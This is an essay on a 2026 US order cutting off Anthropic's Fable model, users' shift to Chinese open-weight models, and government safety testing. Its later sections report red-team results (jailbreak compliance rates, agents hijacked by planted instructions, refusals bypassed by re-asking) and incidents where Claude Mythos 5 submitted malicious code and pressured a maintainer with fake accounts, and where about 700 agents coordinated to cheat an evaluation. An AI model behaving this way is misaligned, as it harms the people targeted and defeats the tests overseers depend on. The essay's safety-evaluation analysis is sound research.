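Very little depended on Fable when it became unavailable, because it had been on sale for only three days. No hospital, for example, had built its work around it. Most customers who came back in July were trying a new product for practically the first time, so returning did not require a difficult decision to trust Anthropic again. Anthropic also included Fable in its main paid plans until 7 July, for up to half of a customer's weekly usage limit, and charged extra for it after that. Heavy use in the first week of July would partly reflect this offer.

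Under the invented figures used earlier, 18 days without the American model would cost the Dutch hospital at most €4,900. The actual cost would be lower because Anthropic's previous model was still available. The June order's effect on the hospital's expectations matters more. The order showed that cutoffs happen, so the hospital should raise its estimate of the chance of one. But this cutoff was short and did not affect older models, so the hospital should lower its estimate of the damage one would do.

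Suppose the hospital raises its estimate of the yearly chance from 2% to 20% and lowers its estimate of the loss from €1 million to €100,000. The expected loss is still €20,000 a year, so the hospital has no reason to change anything. It would not pay €20,000 a year for a backup that prevents four-fifths of the damage, since that would save only €16,000 a year.

A more pessimistic manager could conclude from the same 18 days that the next order might be aimed at Europe, cover every model and last for months. In that case the loss would still be €1 million, and a 10% chance of such an order would be enough to justify the backup. Both views are reasonable. Which manager is right depends on whether the US government would deliberately do to an ally what it did to everyone in June. The June order is little evidence of that, because it was aimed at a software flaw. It is no evidence about the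 older fear that the US government might read the hospital's records, because the government did not ask for anyone's data in its June letter.

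## Usage data and safety tests: does distrust move users to less safe models?

Less than two weeks after the June order, Lo (2026), in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, predicted that foreigners who couldn't use the best American models would mostly switch to "good enough" Chinese ones at a fraction of the price. His column was about a cutoff, but a broader version of the argument would also count against working with the US government on safety, which could do more harm than good if it drives foreign customers to models with weaker protections. That would happen only if cooperation causes distrust, the distrust makes users switch models, and their new models are less safe. The evidence is thinnest on whether cooperation causes distrust.

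### What foreign critics objected to

After the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed "overreliance on certain models" and said it was never a good idea to have only one option, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* called the suspension the "materialisation" of the kill switch. Gartner warned its clients about unpredictable government interventions. All three were worried about losing a service, and none complained that American officials had tested Fable before its release, although this would have been a good time to object.

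The lack of complaints about testing is weak evidence that it causes no distrust, because a cutoff would draw attention away from smaller complaints. Testing could also add to distrust indirectly, by making another cutoff seem more likely. Anthropic promised the government earlier access on the same day the government lifted the controls, which gave foreign buyers some reason to connect testing with cutoffs.

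In the United States, testing has not visibly harmed the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in 2024, and they still dominate AI purchases by American businesses. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending. In July 2026, the month after the order, Anthropic's share of businesses rose 1.1 percentage points to 43.5%, and OpenAI's rose slightly to 39.7%. The same figures for Dutch or Brazilian businesses would be far more useful for judging the effect on adoption abroad.

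### Chinese models on OpenRouter

The most detailed public record of movement between models comes from OpenRouter, an American service that lets software developers use hundreds of models through one connection. It counts tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Chinese open models handled 1.2% of its tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30% at times in 2025, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*.

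The change in 2026 was much larger. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports that Chinese models processed less than half as many tokens as American ones at the start of the year and overtook them several times after February. Their traffic then more than doubled between the end of May and the end of June. The later figures in the table are from two 2026 Yicai Global articles, *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* and *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*.

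| Week in 2026 | Chinese models (trillion tokens) | American models (trillion tokens) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last week of June | 25 | about 14 | 1.8 |
| 7–13 September | 61.2 | 21.8 | 2.8 |
| 16–22 November (nine most-used models only) | 111.2 | 19.2 | 5.8 |

Nikkei Asia gives the June order as one cause of the surge, along with price, but the timing fits that explanation only loosely. Yicai Global reported that Chinese models had led for 30 straight weeks up to 22 November, so the streak began in the week ending 3 May, almost six weeks before the order. Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese companies made the four most-used models in the week of the order, although customers didn't lose Fable until that Friday evening. Z.ai, a Beijing company, then released a strong and cheap open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June. Monthly totals can't separate the effect of the order from that of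 a model released four days later.

Most of the Chinese lead in the table also built up after Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July. In the November week, one inexpensive DeepSeek model accounted for 65 trillion tokens, more than half of the Chinese total.

Token counts are a poor guide to how many people switched. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) attributes 79% of November's tokens to agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task. An agent's average request in October was about 24 times as long as a person's, so one programmer can use more tokens than a clinic of doctors typing questions. OpenRouter's counts also exclude traffic sent directly to a developer, or through a cloud company or consumer app.

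A falling share doesn't mean that customers left, either. Open-weight models from all countries rose from 31% of OpenRouter's tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026. But weekly traffic grew from 5.4 trillion tokens to 250 trillion over the same period, so the use of closed models increased roughly fifteenfold even as their share fell. Closed models still account for nearly three-quarters of spending.

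### American firms switched too

American companies have increased their use of Chinese models, though they have little reason to fear an order aimed at foreigners. In July 2026, 许 reported in *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI*, using OpenRouter's figures, that Chinese models had handled more than 30% of American companies' tokens every week since 8 February, with a peak of 46%. The average over the previous 12 months was 11%. This suggests that distrust of Washington is not the main reason for using Chinese models.

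This comparison is imperfect because Americans also lost Fable in June, and some may have concluded that any closed model could disappear. Chinese models also seem to have had a higher share across the whole platform than among American companies, which could partly reflect extra reluctance abroad. But customers outside the United States include Chinese developers and many people in poorer countries, who would lean towards cheap Chinese models even without a scandal.

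The companies that explained their choice mostly cited cost. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, said it had cut its AI spending nearly in half by moving much of its work to Chinese models and taking other steps. Lindy, a start-up, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June and expected to save millions of dollars. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) likewise attributes the global spread of Chinese models to lower prices and better performance.

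### Price, openness and availability

The price gap is large, but its size depends on how it is measured. Sinolytics, a consultancy, compares prices per token and finds Claude Opus 4.8 about 89 times as expensive as DeepSeek's V4 Flash. Models use different numbers of tokens for the same job, so cost per finished task is a better measure. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that tasks both models always solved cost $15.17 each with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. At those prices, a hospital might switch even if it fully trusted the US government.

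Other customers want a model they can adapt and keep. Thomson Reuters, for example, moved some document review from Claude to a model it had built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Such customers will often end up with a Chinese model because, as Nolan reports, the most capable open-weight model has come from a Chinese developer in almost every month of 2026. At Vercel, another company that routes developers' requests, open models' share of tokens rose from 28% to 62% within two months, according to it-daily's *Growing price pressure in the AI market*.

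Download counts show a similar pattern in even less detail. BestHub's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead*, citing Stanford researchers, reports that Chinese developers had 17.1% of model downloads in the year to August 2025 and American developers had 15.8%. The figures don't show where users live. Downloads also vary widely between models. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads in its first month as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss had in its own, so an American open-weight model can also attract many users.

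Microsoft is the main source on differences between countries. It estimates AI use from anonymised data on its own products, adjusted for each country's population, devices and internet access. ClickOrlando (2026) reports Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's market share as 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 49% in Cuba, and says that adoption stayed low in Europe and North America. DeepSeek was popular in many places where Huawei and other Chinese makers had installed it on their phones as the default chatbot.

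American services face restrictions in Belarus and Cuba, so people there may use DeepSeek because they lack access to OpenAI's models, rather than because they distrust the company. Usage in these countries does suggest that people turn to Chinese models when they can't get American ones. However, the restrictions there have no end date, while the June order lasted 18 days.

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) and *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) both measure the share of people who used any generative AI product, so a Dutch user who moved from Claude to DeepSeek would not change the figure. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, used a more suitable measure, counting monthly visits from 135 countries to seven American and 13 Chinese chatbot sites (Conversable Economist, 2026). Their data end in May 2025. Extending the data through 2026 would show whether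 visits from Europe shifted after 12 June, but would still not capture use of downloaded models.

European businesses seem reluctant to leave so far. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* describes companies warning that isolation would make them less efficient. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some uses. Using them that way would be the kind of hedge the buyer's rule predicts, and on OpenRouter it would look much like a small switch.

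### The bans on DeepSeek

Foreign governments have also worried about what Beijing could demand from DeepSeek, whose privacy policy said it stored users' data in China. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and in February Australia banned its products from government devices. That June Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to consider removing the app from their German stores, because DeepSeek had not shown that Germans' data was protected in China to a standard equivalent to the EU's. The EU's top court had twice applied much the same test in striking down arrangements for transferring data to the US.

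Officials were willing to act on distrust of a foreign government. But the bans mostly covered DeepSeek's own app and service, and anyone could still download the model. Microsoft banned its employees from using the app but offered DeepSeek's R1 model to customers on its own cloud. The two decisions are consistent because conversations with Microsoft's copy went to Microsoft, not DeepSeek.

Few people in Europe use the app, but developers use DeepSeek's models heavily. Distrust seems to have changed who hosted the model more than which model people used. An American company could get a similar benefit abroad only by publishing its models' weights or letting someone else run a closed model, as Google does with its disconnected version of Gemini.

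### What running a model locally solves

A Dutch hospital that ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines would keep its data away from Z.ai and protect itself from the sudden loss of a hosted model.

The hospital would need costly hardware to run GLM-5.2 itself. CAISI ran the model on some of Nvidia's best chips. Many customers will rent a server instead. If an American cloud company owns the server, American authorities could again use a warrant to obtain the hospital's prompts.

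The downloaded model also retains whatever behavior Z.ai trained into it. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, and hosting it in Rotterdam would not change that. A developer could in principle train a model to misbehave only in response to a rare cue, and a hospital would be unlikely to detect this.

Running a model locally also creates a problem for people other than the customer. Once others hold copies of the model, the developer can't watch for misuse, ban a user or push out a better safeguard, and users can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The same features that protect customers from governments therefore make it harder for the developer to stop criminals.

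### Tests of Chinese models

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025 and reported poor security. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had inserted into their work.

A newer Chinese model did better in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Testers had models work in a simulated office and hid attacks in the emails, documents and calendar entries. Even the best of 31 publicly available attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American models.

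CAISI's misuse tests of GLM-5.2 had mixed results. The model refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as evading common security defences, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten practical tasks in building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did. The biology test scored detail without checking accuracy, so a detailed but wrong answer would count as dangerous.

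In these misuse tests, CAISI ran the American models with the filters that ordinary customers get, but ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers, without any filters Z.ai may apply to its hosted service. This difference was probably justified, because it reflects the choice between paying for access to Claude and downloading GLM-5.2. Customers of Z.ai's hosted service might get different results.

The Chinese models were also less capable, which limits the harm they can do. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on a test of building exploits, while Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, both with their outer filters switched off. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that DeepSeek's overall abilities also lag.

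CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which helps American companies sell abroad, and the US is China's main rival. Its first DeepSeek report listed weak adoption among the models' shortcomings, which reads more like marketing than safety testing. Some of its tests are also private, so others can't repeat them. But CAISI also praised GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, which it would be unlikely to do if it only wanted to frighten buyers.

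The British institute reached broadly similar conclusions, and Britain, though an American ally, has no comparable AI industry to defend. The institute found that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Safeguards barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused requests, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again.

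An early test by Cisco, which sells AI security products, suggests that a model's country of origin may matter less to its safety than whether its weights are open. In January 2025, Cisco's researchers used an automated jailbreak to try 50 harmful prompts on several models. The attack worked every time on DeepSeek's R1, 96% of the time on Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model from Meta, and 26% of the time on OpenAI's closed o1-preview.

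### Caution in China, misconduct in America

Some Chinese developers have become more careful. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026). The previous version scored only 33%, so the new one is still much better at hacking. But leaving material out of training is a sensible precaution for an open-weight model, because a user can't restore missing knowledge just by removing the model's refusals.

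*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August while selected security partners evaluated it. Two weeks is a short time to test a model whose release can't be undone, but critics might have expected Z.ai to skip pre-release testing.

American developers that cooperate with governments on testing have also had serious incidents. In the British institute's July 2026 test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, though the institute said no harm resulted. When the institute later replayed the scenario, telling Claude that the target was a real person with no part in the test didn't reduce the attacks (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a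 test, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

Nolan reports a larger incident at OpenAI, in which about 700 agents took part in a seven-day attack involving OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Agents had been coordinating ways to cheat on a hacking evaluation.

These incidents make it risky to assume that a customer who leaves Anthropic for Z.ai always moves to a more dangerous model. An open-weight model is probably easier for criminals to misuse, but a weaker model might be safer if the worry is that it will act on its own against its users' wishes. The incidents don't show that American models are less safe than Chinese ones, because the institute had switched off Mythos 5's cybersecurity safeguards and an agent needs considerable skill to do this sort of damage.

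### How many users can leave before cooperation backfires

Suppose each user of an American model causes one unit of harm a year on average. Safety cooperation cuts that by a fraction r. It also makes a share d of the users leave for models that cause k times the original harm. The average harm per original user is then:

(1 − d)(1 − r) + dk

For k above 1, this is lower than the original harm of 1 when:

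d < r / (k − 1 + r)

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 foreign offices cause 1,000 units of harm before any cooperation. Cooperation reduces harm by 10% at the offices that stay, but those that leave switch to models that are five times as harmful as the original was before cooperation. If 20 offices leave, total harm is 980 × 0.9 + 20 × 5 = 982 units, slightly less than before. If 50 leave, it is 950 × 0.9 + 50 × 5 = 1,105 units, so cooperation has increased total harm.

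The table gives the largest share of users that can leave before the total rises.

| Harm prevented by cooperation (r) | Alternative twice as harmful (k = 2) | Five times (k = 5) | Twelve times (k = 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% | 4.3% |

If testing prevents only a tenth of the harm and the alternatives are five times as harmful, losing about one customer in 40 to those alternatives because of distrust is enough to undo the benefit.

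Nobody has measured any of the three quantities, however. CAISI found two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent, so r is presumably above zero, but a percentage of harm can't be calculated from two flaws. The 12-fold difference in hijacking from the first DeepSeek evaluation is one possible value for k, but GLM-5.2's results suggest a much lower one for that risk, and the ratio could differ again for biology or fraud. Compliance with a harmful request also doesn't always lead to harm, since many of the people asking could never carry out the plan.

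The quantity d covers only customers who leave because of the safety cooperation. The rise in open-weight traffic on OpenRouter is not an estimate of d, because much of that traffic is new and price explains a good deal of the rest. Neither Coinbase nor Lindy named pre-release testing as a reason for switching. A value of several per cent would be surprising unless at least a few customers gave that reason.

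### Harms that don't depend on the number of users

The sum works for harms that become more common as more people use a careless model, such as phishing emails and bad medical summaries, but not for a rare catastrophe, such as a group using a model to help make a biological weapon. The group might need only one downloaded copy, which it can get whether 2% or 20% of hospitals have switched. In that case, what developers publish matters far more than d. Testing may also matter more than the sum implies, if it catches a dangerous ability in the most capable model.

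The customers who leave are also not a random sample. If they are mostly people who want to avoid safety checks, even a tiny d could mean a lot of harm. If they are hospitals and ministries with sensitive data, as the buyer's rule suggests, they probably cause less harm than average wherever they go.

The calculation also leaves out price competition. Shinichi Takayanagi of Boston Consulting Group told Nikkei Asia that cheap open models could force American companies to lower their prices, invest too little and neglect safety. That could happen even if no developer let a government test its models.

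### Is the problem testing or cutoffs?

One can plausibly argue that cooperation with the government backfires. Officials who see a model early have more chances to withhold it from foreigners, and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. If delays and cutoffs become routine, foreign developers will build on models whose weights they can keep. Today those are often Chinese models, with safeguards that users can remove. Companies that have rebuilt their products around them may not return to American models when Washington relaxes its restrictions.

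A defender of cooperation would answer that this is an argument against cutoffs, not testing. A government can order a company to withdraw a model the government has never tested, and a report from Amazon, not a CAISI test, led to the June order. Testing might prevent such orders by finding flaws while the developer can still fix them quietly. Chinese models were already gaining users before June, including among American firms, so ending the testing agreements would probably bring few customers back.

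The evidence so far favors the defender. But the defender's argument depends on the US government keeping testing separate from cutoffs, and the terms of Fable's return tied the two together.

### Testing by several governments

If several governments tested a model together, foreign customers wouldn't have to rely on the US government alone for the results, and no single country's agencies would have exclusive early access to it. The United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI testing institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. NIST notes that the network has since published a list of key practices and open questions for measuring AI systems.

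In November 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers found that public jailbreaks bypassed its built-in safeguards in most cases. Singapore later led Japan, Kenya, France, the UK and others in testing two open-weight models in ten languages, and they found that the models' safety behaviour varied by language. This finding is useful to foreign buyers because a test in English may reveal little about how a model behaves in Kiswahili.

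The most detailed recent test is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes had the Chinese model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it finished the attack in one of ten attempts. In 41 exploit-building tasks, it never gained full control of a target, while the best models did so in about 20. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack or the exploit tasks.

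The network had no active defenders, so one success in ten doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run hospital's systems. A test of a Chinese model by two allied governments will also not convince everyone. A sceptical buyer in Brazil or India would learn more if the test included a government outside the alliance, and if the same group published unfavourable results for an American model.

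Anyone can test an open-weight model after its release, but an outside institute needs the developer's permission to test a closed one, and Anthropic declined to give the British institute Mythos 5.1 before release. The unpublished American framework may also limit what developers can share with other governments. Even if European officials attended every test, they could not block an export-control order. The Dutch hospital would know more about the model's flaws but still have no guarantee that it could keep using the model.
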